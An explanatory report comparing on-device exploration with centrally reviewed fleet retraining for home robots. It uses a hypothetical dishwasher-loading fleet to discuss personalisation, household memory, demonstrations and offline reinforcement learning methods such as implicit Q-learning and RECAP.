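# Should Home Robots Explore on Their Own or Learn from Fleet Data? On-Device Exploration and Central Retraining Compared

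## What it means for a home robot to explore, and what it means to retrain a fleet

A home robot does physical chores in a home, such as folding laundry, tidying a room or loading a dishwasher. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers already sell in large numbers, but each does one narrow job. Developers are working on robots with arms and hands that can handle ordinary objects in homes no engineer has visited. Kitchens differ, appliances wear out and families have their own habits, so these robots will meet things their makers did not prepare them for. The manufacturer therefore has to decide how a robot will improve after it is sold.

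Home robots can learn in two main ways. In on-device exploration, a robot in a customer's home tries actions partly to see what they do, and changes its own behaviour based on the results. In fleet-level offline learning, every robot of a model runs the same fixed program and logs its ordinary work. The manufacturer retrains that program centrally on the pooled logs, reviews the new version and sends it to all the robots. "Offline" here means that the learning uses records of past work and involves no new trials, whether or not the robots are connected to the internet.

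Suppose a manufacturer has a fleet of 10,000 robots that load dishwashers. In one robot's home, the lower rack slides stiffly, so the usual pull brings it only partway out. The family also wants its mugs on the top rack. The fleet, the home and all their figures are hypothetical, but the fleet's size is plausible. 1X (2026), which makes the humanoid home robot NEO, says its California factory can build 10,000 robots a year.

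### How a robot learns a chore

A robot's policy is the learned program that turns what the robot senses, and what it is asked to do, into movements. In 2026 a policy is usually a large neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights, the many numbers its behaviour depends on, and so changes what the robot does.

The most common form is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. Anthropic, which has tested language models as supervisors of VLAs, describes them as pretrained policies that control a robot arm. "Pretrained" means that developers train the network on a broad body of data before training it on a particular chore. Rivière and Denain (2026) found in *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, that every leading company tackling the hardest household and industrial tasks builds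 on a broadly pretrained model of some kind. For the harder tasks, these companies still train the model further on data from the task itself.

Much of that data consists of demonstrations. A person does the chore, often by steering the robot's arms from a distance (teleoperation), and training adjusts the weights until the policy's movements resemble the person's. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the man who devised the test describes how somebody teleoperates the robot through the task hundreds of times and developers train a model on the result. A policy that learns only in this way copies what people did, so if none of them encountered a stiff rack, it has no example of how to open one.

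Reinforcement learning instead trains the robot on the results of its actions. The designer defines a reward, a number that scores each result, such as 1 if the rack slides out, 0 if it stays put, and well below zero if a glass breaks. Training then makes the robot more likely to repeat actions that led to higher rewards. The robot has to try different actions so that their results can be compared. If it always pulls the same way, it can learn that this pull fails on this rack, but not that a different pull would succeed.

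A rollout is one recorded attempt at a task by the robot's own policy. An intervention is a stretch of a rollout in which a person takes over and corrects the robot. Embodied AI (2026) says its factory robot, AIR, starts each job under a human operator's control, and the company's software learns from the recorded runs until the robot can do the task itself, typically within a month. The operator then stays on hand for anything the robot has not met before, and the next robot can use what the first one learned. The company is describing its own product, but its account clearly shows how a fleet can learn from demonstrations, then from rollouts with interventions, and then share what was learned, without any robot having to experiment.

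### What counts as exploration

An exploratory action is one the robot chooses at least partly to find out what happens, rather than because it is the best one known. Suppose the ordinary pull has failed on the stiff rack. The robot might pull harder because the policy's experience with other racks favours a firmer pull, which only uses what the policy has already learned. It would be exploring if it lifted the front edge of the rack while pulling to see what happens, because it had no good estimate of the result.

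A robot explores only if it chooses some movements for the information they will bring, so neither clumsiness nor a first attempt at an unfamiliar job is exploration in itself. Company language blurs this distinction. In January 2026 1X announced a new model for NEO under the headline "NEO's Starting to Learn On Its Own", and the company's AI page invites people to ask the robot for anything and watch it attempt the task autonomously. A robot that makes its best guess at an unseen chore is applying old training to a new case, which is generalisation, and it learns from the attempt only if something in the system changes afterwards.

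The simplest way to explore is at random. With some small probability, written ε, the robot replaces its best-known action with a random one, or it adds a little random variation to every movement. This is easy to build but scales badly to chores with many steps. Suppose, again hypothetically, that freeing the rack takes four unusual choices in a row and the robot makes each with probability 0.05. It then completes the sequence with probability 0.05⁴, or about six times in a million attempts.

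Curiosity-driven exploration gives the search a direction. "Curiosity" is the field's name for an extra term in the reward:

total reward = task reward + β × bonus

The number β sets the weight of new information relative to loading the dishes. Designers commonly define the bonus in one of two ways.

- A novelty bonus is high in situations the robot has rarely met. One version is 1/√n, where n counts earlier visits to similar situations; another uses the error in the robot's own prediction of what it would see next.
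- A learning-progress bonus is high where that prediction error is falling. It equals the error some time ago minus the error now.

A robot rewarded for prediction error can keep collecting reward for playing with the kitchen tap, because splashing water stays hard to predict. Under a learning-progress bonus, the reward for the tap soon stops because the predictions never improve. The robot gets a large reward for the few pulls it takes to work out how the rack moves, and then that reward stops too. Neither formula includes protection for the family's glasses, so designers have to add it separately.

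Exploration can also take place outside the home. 1X runs reinforcement learning in many parallel simulations, where a robot can fall over repeatedly without damage. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* explains that a simulator can run through myriad repetitions of a movement in seconds. It also describes a drawback that Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls the "blind gymnast" problem: the robot performs its routine impressively until an unexpected kerb or small child gets in the way. The dispute over home robots is about physical trials in a customer's kitchen, with a real stiff rack and real crockery.

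### Four questions inside one choice

The choice between exploring and retraining bundles together four decisions that a manufacturer can make separately:

1. Does the robot act in order to learn?
2. Where do the weights change?
3. When does a change take effect?
4. Who approves it?

Different answers give different regimes, five of which cover most of what a company might build. With a frozen policy, the robot keeps the weights it came with. A household memory adds stored facts and preferences that the frozen policy reads as input, so the robot's behaviour changes but its weights do not. Fleet-level offline learning and on-device exploration are the two approaches described above. The fleet online loop lies between them. Robots send experience to a central learner, which continually sends back updated policies without a review of each version.

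| Regime | Does the robot act in order to learn? | Where do the weights change? | When does a change take effect? | Who approves it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | No | Nowhere | Never | The manufacturer, once, before sale |
| Frozen policy with household memory | No | Nowhere; only the stored facts change | As soon as the robot stores the fact | The owner who states the preference, within limits the manufacturer set |
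| Fleet-level offline learning | Not in the basic form | On the manufacturer's servers | With the next release | The manufacturer, version by version |
| Fleet online loop | Often, but not necessarily | On the manufacturer's servers | Continually | Nobody version by version; the manufacturer approves the learning procedure |
| On-device exploration | Yes | In the robot | During or soon after practice | Nobody outside the home; the manufacturer approves the procedure and its limits in advance |

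The dishwasher home gives an example of each row. A robot with a frozen policy fails to pull out the rack and tries the same pull again the next day. With a household memory, it can start putting mugs on the top rack the day the family asks, if its policy can already act on such a request. Under fleet-level offline learning, the failed pulls are logged with those from other stiff racks, and a later release may handle all of these racks better. The fleet online loop could deliver the same improvement much sooner, but it could also spread a mistake to 10,000 kitchens just as quickly. The exploring robot works on its own rack until it finds a pull that succeeds, and its solution stays in that kitchen unless someone collects it.

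The features in the last row can occur separately, though people often treat them as a package. A robot can learn on the device without exploring, that is, without taking actions to gain information. It might train an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a fixed shared policy, using only the corrections its owner makes during ordinary work. This removes the risk of plates broken in experiments, but leaves the risk of drift, a gradual change in behaviour after deployment that nobody decided on.

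A fleet can also explore. The manufacturer could have 100 of its 10,000 robots (again hypothetical) try the lift-and-pull on stiff racks, log the results, retrain centrally and put the new policy through a release gate, the tests it must pass before it reaches customers' robots. The trials put those 100 homes at physical risk, but the manufacturer still reviews every change to the weights. Arguments about the danger of experiments therefore apply only to the first question, while arguments for central review apply to the other three. Much of the disagreement over "robots that learn by themselves" comes from treating these questions as one.

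### Home robots in late 2026

NEO is the product closest to the case at hand, since 1X is selling it to households as a general helper. According to 1X's *NEO* product page, the robot arrives with "basic autonomy", gains abilities over time and has a memory that it uses to personalise the owner's experience. For complex tasks NEO does not know, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee supervises it remotely. The Robot Report reports that 1X promised NEO would, from the first day, open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night, with more abilities to come through software updates. The Czech technology site SMARTmania wrote in November 2026 that cooking is blocked entirely at the start and that the remote sessions are also used to improve the underlying model. In the table's terms, NEO appears to combine a shared policy with a household memory and central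 retraining.

Outsiders can't easily judge what NEO can do without help. SMARTmania describes an early press trial in which a person in a virtual-reality headset steered the robot the whole time. NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. The model that 1X introduced in January is supposed to reduce the need for such help, but it needed twelve seconds of computation to plan five seconds of movement, and it had trouble with pouring.

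It is also unclear whether any paying customer has a NEO yet. In April 1X said that robots from the new production line were going to its research laboratory and to internal home testing, with the first customer shipments planned for 2026. By November employees had received early units for their own homes, and SMARTmania reported that deliveries to some American customers were still expected before the end of the year. 1X says the first year's output sold out in five days, but a reservation requires only a refundable $200 deposit.

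*San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reports that the start-up Tau Robotics sends humanoid robots to clean the homes of selected applicants in San Francisco for 30 dollars an hour, and that a person at a central location operates each one with help from AI. Kurir's *Počelo je, snimci obilaze svet* describes a test by a MarketWatch journalist in October, in which two of these robots vacuumed, dusted and cleaned floors well but had much more difficulty loading the dishwasher. Since people were doing most of the steering, the difficulty presumably lay partly in the robots' hands and in what the operators could see and feel through them, and no method of training the policy will fix all of that.

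The best recent result for a robot working without an operator comes from Figure, another American humanoid maker. In September it tested its Helix 2.5 model on tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed in 30 homes that were not used in training. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that the robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model that had not first trained on Figure's dataset of human behaviour. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that Figure used a fixed version of the system for each task and did not adapt it from house to house. The policy was therefore frozen, and the jump from 9% to 56% came from better training before the robots entered the homes. The company reported these results itself, and they have not been independently peer-reviewed. Even if they are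 accurate, a robot that succeeds 56% of the time at a daily chore would leave it unfinished about three days a week.

Independent assessments are less favorable. In February, before Figure's test, Rivière and Denain rated laundry folding and bedroom tidying as "validated in lab", which on their scale means that real-world deployment could be considered. Kitchen cleaning, plant watering and taking out the trash had "significant limits" even in the laboratory, and cooking was at an early research stage. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, cites Stanford's AI Index for the 88% failure rate. That rate depends heavily on which chores are counted, so it does not contradict Figure's 56% on three chores, but together the two numbers give an idea of how uneven the robots' abilities are.

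Dishwasher loading falls somewhere in the middle. In January Figure released a demonstration of its robot unloading, reloading and starting a dishwasher. Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, counts 61 actions over four minutes without human intervention. Rivière and Denain considered Figure's dishwasher work the most complete that any company had shown, but noted that the robot handled only larger items, not forks or knives, and that Figure had not shown it working in a new kitchen. In their view, robots may have more trouble with changes within a kitchen than with a new one. The dishes may differ, food may be dried on, or the dishwasher may be nearly full instead of nearly empty, and nobody had tested those variations.

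## Sorting out what a robot has to learn in each home

Before choosing how its robots should learn, a manufacturer needs to know what they need to learn. A robot can learn some differences between homes by asking one question, while others take hours of training. It helps to sort these differences into four classes.

- A fact is a piece of information about the home that someone can state and the robot can store, such as which rack the mugs go on.
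- A preference concerns how the robot does a job it can already do: in what order it loads the dishes, how fast it moves, how far it keeps from people.
- A skill is a movement that the policy cannot yet perform reliably, such as opening this stiff rack.
- Calibration corrects for the condition of one robot, such as a worn elbow joint that leaves its hand slightly too low.

Two questions settle most doubtful cases. The first is whether the robot could do the right thing today if somebody told it what they wanted. If so, it has to learn a fact or a preference. If not, the second question is whether a new robot of the same model would have the same trouble in that kitchen. If it would, the robot lacks a skill; otherwise it needs calibration.

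| | Asking the owner | Household memory | A few demonstrations and an adapter | Trial and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact: the mugs go on the top rack | One question is enough | Keeps the answer | Works, but is slow to change later | No use, since mugs come out clean from either rack |
| Preference: load the glasses last | Good, if the owner can put the wish into words | Keeps the answer, but the policy must be able to act on it | Useful for a manner that is hard to describe | Worth considering only if the policy never behaves in the way the owner wants |
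| Skill: open the stiff rack | The owner can warn that it sticks | Can hold the warning, but not the movement | Usually the first thing to try | Worth considering if demonstrations fail |
| Calibration: allow for the worn joint | The owner rarely knows | Can hold the measured error | One demonstration may help | A few scripted test movements are usually enough |

Test movements for a worn joint count as exploration, but the manufacturer programs them in advance and the arm makes them in empty space, so they carry very little of the risk that makes exploration controversial.

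### Measuring the gap

The personalisation gap is the difference, in one home, between the best policy for that home and the shared policy:

gap in home h = J_h(best policy for home h) − J_h(shared policy)

J_h is a policy's expected performance in home h, for example the share of evenings on which it loads the dishwasher properly. Suppose the shared policy succeeds on 60% of evenings in the home with the stiff rack, and the best possible policy for that home would succeed on 85%. Home-specific learning can then add at most 25 percentage points. The remaining 15 points of failure come from limits such as the shape of the robot's fingers.

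The gap also depends on what J measures. If engineers count a load as proper whenever the dishes fit and nothing breaks, a robot can ignore everything the family asked for and still show no gap. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores task completion and preference satisfaction separately on 312 simulated tasks. A robot told to put a mug on the table may also have to keep away from part of the table or turn the handle outward. If the user likes to protect the table's surface, the robot should choose a coaster.

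### What a shared policy can manage in an unfamiliar home

A better shared policy shrinks the gap without any learning in the home. The company Physical Intelligence measured this effect in *π0.5* (2025), its paper on the VLA of the same name. The researchers trained versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version used the same number of distinct samples, so the comparison tested the variety of the data, not the amount. They then tested the robots in mock homes absent from the training data, where the robots had to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket, and make a bed. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations.

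The researchers also trained a control model on data from the test homes themselves. It did about as well as the 104-location model, which had no data from those homes. On these chores, then, data from the home added little beyond what training in many other locations had provided. When the team left out the broader training data, such as data from other robots and the web, performance was much worse, even for a model trained on the test homes.

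This is the best available evidence that the gap is often small, but it covers simple chores, and the scoring counted completed steps rather than what the residents wanted. Tests in three real homes gave results similar to those in the mock homes. The paper also reports persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that were physically hard for the robot to open. A stiff dishwasher rack is the same kind of problem. A good average across many homes can hide a home where the robot fails every day.

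Later work shows the same upward trend. In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, Xiaomi Robotics (2026) trained a model on people's movements recorded with handheld grippers, then on robot data, and tested it in unseen rooms with unseen objects. Across four tidying tasks, the model succeeded in 26% of trials when trained without the recordings, 53% with an eighth of the 20,000-hour set, and 75% with the whole set. The last doubling of the recordings added six points. In the simulated kitchens of *RoboCasa365* (2026), success in new kitchens rose from 29.6% to 39.6% when the number of training kitchens increased from 5 to 25, but only to 44.7% with 2,500.

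Tests in "unseen" homes can overstate how well a model generalises if those homes resemble the training homes. The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models when training robots* notes that Physical Intelligence drew criticism in April for claiming that a later model, π0.7, could generalise, when the model may have been recalling similar training data. A manufacturer should therefore test its policy in a random sample of homes and also in homes chosen because they are unusual.

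### When local measurements beat the fleet average

Some differences between homes are quantities that a robot can measure. Suppose it needs to know how far to pull out the lower rack before it can reach the back row. The true distance varies between homes with variance t², and one observation in a home has noise variance s². If the robot averages n observations of its own, its expected squared error is s²/n. If it uses the average of a very large fleet, its expected squared error is t², because the fleet knows the average well but this home differs from it. Local estimation wins when

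s²/n < t², or n > s²/t².

With hypothetical values of t = 2 cm and s = 6 cm, the threshold is 36/4 = 9, so the robot needs more than nine observations of its own before it should use them instead of the fleet average.

The robot can also combine the two averages, giving its own the weight n/(n + s²/t²) and the fleet average the rest. The expected squared error is then s²/(n + s²/t²). In this example that is 36/(n + 9), which is lower than the error from using either average alone at every n.

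| Local observations | Expected squared error, local only (cm²) | Fleet average only (cm²) | Weighted mix (cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 36 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |

*Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) found the same threshold for federated learning, in which participants combine models but keep their raw data to themselves. In its example, the noise variance is 10 and the variance between participants is 1, so the threshold is 10 samples. Three participants with five samples each have an expected error of 2 alone and 1.3 together. With 25 samples each, they do better alone, with an error of 0.4 instead of 0.8. Weighting the models can make collaboration worthwhile even above the threshold. With 30 samples each, it reduces the error from 0.333 alone to 0.278. Simulations in *A Non-parametric View of FedAvg and FedProx* (2021) show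 that pooling helps less as participants become more different, and that it helps participants with little data much more than those with plenty, so a newly installed robot has the most to gain from fleet data.

The formula also helps explain why the four classes need different methods. When an owner answers a clear question, s is close to zero, and one answer is better than any fleet average. Measuring the rack takes longer, but the robot gets an observation every time it loads the dishwasher, so at one load a day it passes the threshold on the tenth day without any exploratory actions. A worn joint breaks the assumption behind the formula because it shifts every measurement in the same direction, so averaging more of them only makes the robot more certain of a wrong number. For some differences, the average isn't useful. If half the families want their mugs on the top rack and half on the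 bottom, the average position is between the racks, which suits neither group.

### Asking and remembering

For facts and most preferences, the robot has to detect that it lacks some information and then store the answer. *ADAPT* (2025) addresses the first step. During training, a planning model compares the action it predicted with the one the user wanted and checks whether an unknown preference explains the difference. If so, it generates a question, such as which toppings the user likes on a sweet breakfast.

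The robot does not have to ask about every case. TidyBot, a research robot from 2023, used a language model to turn a few examples of where someone keeps things into general sorting rules. *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback* (2024) describes a system that applies a user's remarks about one task to others. If a user has told it not to cook the pasta because they are particular about food, it should infer that it may prepare the ingredients for an omelette but leave the cooking to them. Some robots also learn by watching. *PARAssist* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a robot that inferred a user's preferred order of steps while the user did their own part of a shared task, such as making pizza.

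The household memory in *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) is simply a set of text files that hold preferences and lasting instructions. The robot's planner reads them when they are relevant, but the files cannot control the motors, and separate software on the robot still runs the safety checks. An owner could read such a file, correct a line or delete it, which isn't possible with a network's weights. The file also records the family's habits, so the manufacturer has to protect it.

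The evidence that memory works on real robots is encouraging but thin. In *CarryOn* (2026), a robot arm made sandwiches for a user who mentioned preferences among unrelated remarks and later revised them. The system followed the revised preferences in 20 of 24 subtasks, which may be good enough for matters of taste but not for an allergy. Participants in the user study in *M2HRI* (2026) rated robots with long-term memory much higher for awareness of their preferences, but these ratings measure impressions, not how well the robots did their tasks. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that π0.5, which has no memory, beat a model built around memory by 21.5% to 15.0% on a set of simulated tasks, even though more than two thirds of the steps required memory. The survey recommends that developers compare the same system with and without its memory, and manufacturers should do so too.

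Photographs can sometimes store a fact better than words. In *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, Lee, Mo and Han (2025) gave a robot about five photographs of an object that belonged to the user. Their software finds the object in the camera image, tints it and changes the instruction from "my cup" to, say, "the red cup". The VLA's weights stay fixed. When a real arm had to choose between the user's object and two lookalikes, it selected the right one in 80% of trials, up from 30%. With detailed verbal descriptions, it did so in at most 45%. Success at picking the object up and placing it rose from 18.8% to 58.8%. In about half of the remaining failures on the real arm, the robot located the right object but lacked the skill to complete the movement.

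A stored preference is also useless if the policy doesn't follow it. Li and colleagues found that current VLAs have difficulty following preferences given in words unless they get further training on examples. The manufacturer can do that training centrally, before the robot reaches a home. Once the shared policy has learned to follow instructions like "load the glasses last", the household memory only has to supply the instruction.

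### Showing the robot how

Skills take longer to teach. Xiaomi Robotics taught its model four new tasks with 36 hours of demonstrations, about nine hours per task. The model then succeeded in 75% of trials, compared with 40% for π0.5 trained on the same data. It succeeded in 70% of trials at refilling a printer, one of the hardest tasks. In an experiment in *HiFi-UMI* (2026), success rose from 37.5% with 400 demonstrations to 65% with 800 and 85% with 3,200, but another 3,200 gave no further improvement. If one demonstration took a minute, 400 would take nearly seven hours. Few families would spend that long teaching a robot they bought to save time, so the manufacturer should teach entirely new skills.

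A stiff rack is easier to handle, because the policy can already open other racks and needs to learn only a variant. Dobb-E, a 2023 New York University project, gave an early indication of how much demonstration this might take. Its robot learned simple household tasks, such as opening doors and drawers, from about five minutes of demonstrations each. A remote operator could open the rack a few times, and the manufacturer could train an adapter on the recordings.

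Training an adapter on one home's examples can make the policy worse at things it used to do well. Li and colleagues found that mixing in ordinary demonstrations, which showed no special preference, protected normal performance better than training on the new examples afterwards. But the mixture sometimes made the robot worse at learning preferences about its motion, such as keeping clear of an object. The manufacturer should therefore test an adapter on the whole chore, not just on the rack.

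Owners would probably find it easier to film themselves. The method in *One-shot Human Video-Guided Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) needs only one video of a person doing the task, with no robot demonstrations or further optimisation. But learning from human video depends on a strong shared model. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues found that human data improved robot policies only once the model had trained on enough varied robot data. Physical Intelligence reports a roughly twofold improvement from human data on tasks where robot data is limited. A video also cannot show how hard the person pulled, which matters most with a stiff rack.

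*Domain Arithmetic* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest result for calibration. Its method uses a single demonstration to isolate the change in a VLA's weights that reflects a new camera position or another, similar robot arm, and adds that change to the model. It outperformed other adaptation methods that also had only one demonstration. A worn joint is a smaller change than a new arm, so the method may work there too. It would still be better for a manufacturer to measure the joint first, because a stored correction is easier to check than altered weights.

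### When engineers treat a preference as a skill

Suppose a family wants the plates loaded first, then the cutlery, mugs and glasses, in that order. The robot loads everything neatly but in a different order, and the owner keeps interrupting it. The engineers see many interrupted loads, conclude that the robot is bad at loading in this home and let it practise.

If the reward is 1 for a full dishwasher with nothing broken, all 24 possible loading orders earn the same reward, and the robot can practise for a year without learning which one the family wants. The engineers might then reward loads that the owner does not interrupt, but this makes the reward depend on the owner's reactions. A robot that tried the orders at random, without repeating any, would need 12.5 loads on average to find the right one, when the owner could have told it in a sentence. It might also settle on a wrong order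 because the owner was out that evening and could not interrupt. Once the robot has learned an order into its weights through practice, the family cannot easily change it.

The mistake also spreads if the manufacturer adds this home's recordings to the shared training data as examples of good loading. Suppose 60% of families want the glasses loaded last and 40% want them first. A shared policy that does not know which family it is working for can satisfy at most 60%, however much data it trains on. The same network could satisfy all of them if its input included one line of household memory.

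Even when engineers know a robot is learning a preference, it can misread what people want from their behaviour. In a user study in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), each person gave five demonstrations by steering a robot with a keyboard, and the robot inferred their preferences from these. In several cases it put too much weight on avoiding obstacles. People may have taken wide detours only because the keyboard was awkward to use. A short question after the demonstrations, such as "Should I always stay this far away?", would let the robot tell whether the person wanted that distance or had trouble steering.

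### Where personalisation does need exploration

A robot can learn facts about a home, and most of its owner's preferences, without experimenting there. It may need to experiment when the owner wants behaviour that its policy never produces. The robot then has no good example to show the owner, and if nobody can demonstrate the behaviour, it has to try something new.

Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, studied this case. The robot makes a batch of attempts and the user picks the ones closest to what they want. Training then produces one model of the picked attempts and another of all successful attempts so far, and the next policy exaggerates the difference between them. In idealised form,

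p_next(τ) ∝ p(τ) × (p⁺(τ)/p(τ))^w

where τ is a possible movement, p(τ) its probability under the current policy and p⁺(τ) its probability among the picked attempts. With w = 1 the robot would simply imitate the picked attempts. A larger w pushes it further in the same direction, and the next batch contains behaviour that was very unlikely before.

A real arm that moved a cube to a plate cut its average time from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds over five rounds of 30 attempts. Over three rounds of 50 attempts, it nearly doubled the height at which it carried the cube, from 10.7 to 19.8 cm. Success stayed above 90% in most rounds, but in simulation, more aggressive steering reduced task success by 20% to 30%. In a home that loads its dishwasher once a day, the 150 attempts used in each experiment would take five months, and a family member would have to judge every batch.

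Even these preferences can be learned without trials in the customer's kitchen, because many families want the same things, such as a faster or gentler robot. A manufacturer can train a range of styles once and let each owner choose. The method in *TacStyle* (2026) learns such a range from recorded demonstrations, and the user then adjusts the robot's style with requests like "more gently than before". *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) proposes sorting users with similar preferences into a fixed number of groups, each with its own reward model. Each user then has to judge only a small set of movements, and the manufacturer decides how many groups it can support.

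That leaves physical peculiarities of one home that nobody can describe or demonstrate and that ordinary work does not reveal. The stiff rack may be one. A remote operator sees it through the robot's cameras but may not feel where it catches, and so may fail to open it for the same reason the policy does. The robot could then search for the right angle and force by trial and error in that kitchen, if the chore comes up often enough to justify the effort and a failed pull does no harm. If the fault is common to that model of dishwasher, the manufacturer can buy one and run the trials in its own laboratory.

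## Retraining from logged experience

A manufacturer can check whether its robots have already found a way to open a stiff dishwasher before it buys one to practise on. If each of the hypothetical 10,000 robots loads one dishwasher a day, the fleet pulls out 10,000 lower racks a day. The pulls differ slightly because a policy's movements vary between attempts and remote operators use different techniques. Fleet-level offline learning compares the results of these differences and can spread a good method from one kitchen to all of them, but the logged data contain no evidence about methods that haven't been tried in the fleet.

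### One round of retraining

1. **Choose what to log.** Each record needs the camera images, the positions of the arms and grippers, the instruction, the movement the policy commanded and the policy's version number. It also needs whatever the robot read from its household memory, since families want different things.
2. **Label outcomes.** A person or a program decides whether each rollout succeeded, according to a written rule such as "the rack is fully out within 20 seconds and nothing has broken".
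3. **Mark interventions.** The log has to show when a person took over and when the robot resumed. The person's movements are usually worth copying, while the robot's movements just before the takeover probably contain the mistake. If the load succeeded only because somebody stepped in, it doesn't count as a success for the policy.
4. **Filter.** Engineers remove recordings with a blocked camera or missing data, and set some homes aside for testing. They keep the failures.
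5. **Train.** The new policy learns from the demonstrations, rollouts and interventions collected so far.
6. **Compare.** The old and new policies do the same chores under the same conditions, and the new one then has to pass the release gate.

Weave runs laundry-folding robots in businesses around San Francisco, with remote specialists who intervene when needed. In an account published by Physical Intelligence (2026), Weave reports that adding its data to a shared model's pretraining cut repeated missed grasps by 42% and interventions by 50% per load of laundry. Weave does not give the number of loads or separate the effect of rollouts from that of demonstrations, so the result supports pooling a fleet's data more than any particular way of learning from it.

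### Why copying only the successes wastes data

The simplest way to train on a log is to delete the failures and imitate the rest. Suppose the log contains 10,000 pulls on lower racks, made with two grips. The figures are hypothetical. The last column gives the Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range that probably contains the true success rate.

| Grip | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
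|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one hand on the middle of the front edge | 9,900 | 8,910 | 90% | 89.4–90.6% |
| B: both hands on the front edge | 100 | 97 | 97% | 91.5–99.0% |
| C: lift the front edge while pulling | 0 | 0 | Unknown | None |

A policy that imitates the whole log uses B 1% of the time. If engineers delete the 993 failures, they remove the evidence that A fails more often than B. B appears in 97 of the remaining 9,007 examples, so a policy trained on them uses it 1.08% of the time. The expected success rate rises from 90.07% to 90.08%, although always using B would probably bring it to about 97%.

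Filtering whole rollouts by outcome also treats every movement in a rollout alike. If a robot opens the rack perfectly but then drops a plate, filtering discards the good movement along with the mistake. It also keeps a minute of fumbling with the rack if the robot still finishes the load.

### Giving each action a value

Offline reinforcement learning uses failures by estimating how much each action helped or hurt. A value function, V(s), predicts the total future reward from situation s. An action-value function, Q(s, a), predicts the total future reward if the robot takes action a in that situation. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). If the only reward is 1 for a successful load, V and Q are probabilities of success, and a good grip has a positive advantage because it makes success more likely than it was before.

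This helps with mistakes whose effects appear later. Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 (2025) gives the example of a robot that picks up an espresso machine's portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, at the wrong angle and then can't insert it. The failure occurs at insertion, but a good value function's estimate drops at the grasp, so training discourages that grasp.

A common way to learn Q is to compare each estimate with a slightly later one. Suppose the robot took action a in situation s, received reward r and ended up in situation s′. Training moves Q(s, a) towards the temporal-difference target:

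target = r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the next action, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Because each step's estimate uses the next step's estimate, training can combine good parts of different rollouts, such as a clean pull from a load that later failed and careful stacking from a load that began badly.

The problem is the maximum, which covers every possible next action, including C. A neural network outputs a number for C even though it has never seen the result. Suppose ten unlogged grips would each succeed 60% of the time, and the network's estimate for each is independently 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low with equal probability. At least one estimate will be too high 99.9% of the time, so the maximum will nearly always be 0.8. The target then passes that error back to earlier actions, such as the way the robot reached for the rack.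 A robot learning by trial would use the overrated grip, fail and lower the estimate, but a fixed log has no results for that grip to correct the error.

### Learning from logged actions only

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid the problem by never asking the network to value an action outside the log. They replace the maximum with an expectile, a kind of average that leans towards the higher values. For each situation, V(s) is the number that minimises the average, over logged actions, of

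|τ − 1(u < 0)| × u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 if the action is worse than V(s) and 0 otherwise, so better actions get weight τ and worse ones get 1 − τ. With τ = 0.5, the result is the ordinary mean, and as τ approaches 1, it approaches the best value among the logged actions.

Suppose the log contains two equally common ways to place a bowl, with values of 0.4 and 0.8. The expectile is the V that satisfies τ(0.8 − V) = (1 − τ)(V − 0.4), which gives V = 0.4 + 0.4τ. With τ = 0.7, V is 0.68, and with τ = 0.9 it is 0.76. V can't exceed 0.8. If the network estimates 0.95 for an untried third way, the ordinary target uses that estimate, while implicit Q-learning doesn't.

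The new target for Q(s, a) is r + γV(s′). Kostrikov and colleagues take the expectile over actions and keep an ordinary average over what happened afterwards. Without that average, a poor pull that worked once because someone had left the rack half open could be scored as a good one. The policy then imitates the logged actions, weighting each by exp(β × (Q − V)). A small β makes this close to plain imitation, and a larger β favours the better actions more strongly. On simulated maze tasks that require joining parts of imperfect attempts, the method did significantly better than earlier offline methods.

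A typical setting for τ is 0.7, according to *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026). At that setting, V barely reflects a rare good action. In the three-grip log, τ = 0.7 gives V = 0.902, just above the mean of 0.901, while τ = 0.99 gives V = 0.935. However, a high τ lowered the method's total score by 16.2% in the tests in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023).

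### RECAP and π*0.6

RECAP, which Physical Intelligence introduced in November 2025, applies offline reinforcement learning to a large VLA. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which robots attempt a task, people label the results and sometimes intervene, and the team retrains the model on everything collected so far.

The reward is −1 for every time step except the last, which earns 0 if the attempt succeeded and a large penalty if it failed. The value function therefore learns to predict, as a negative number, how many steps remain until success, and it gives very low values where failure is likely. It learns from what happened after each moment, without taking a maximum over possible actions, so untried movements can't inflate it. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a Q-function would in principle be better, but they found this version simple and highly reliable.

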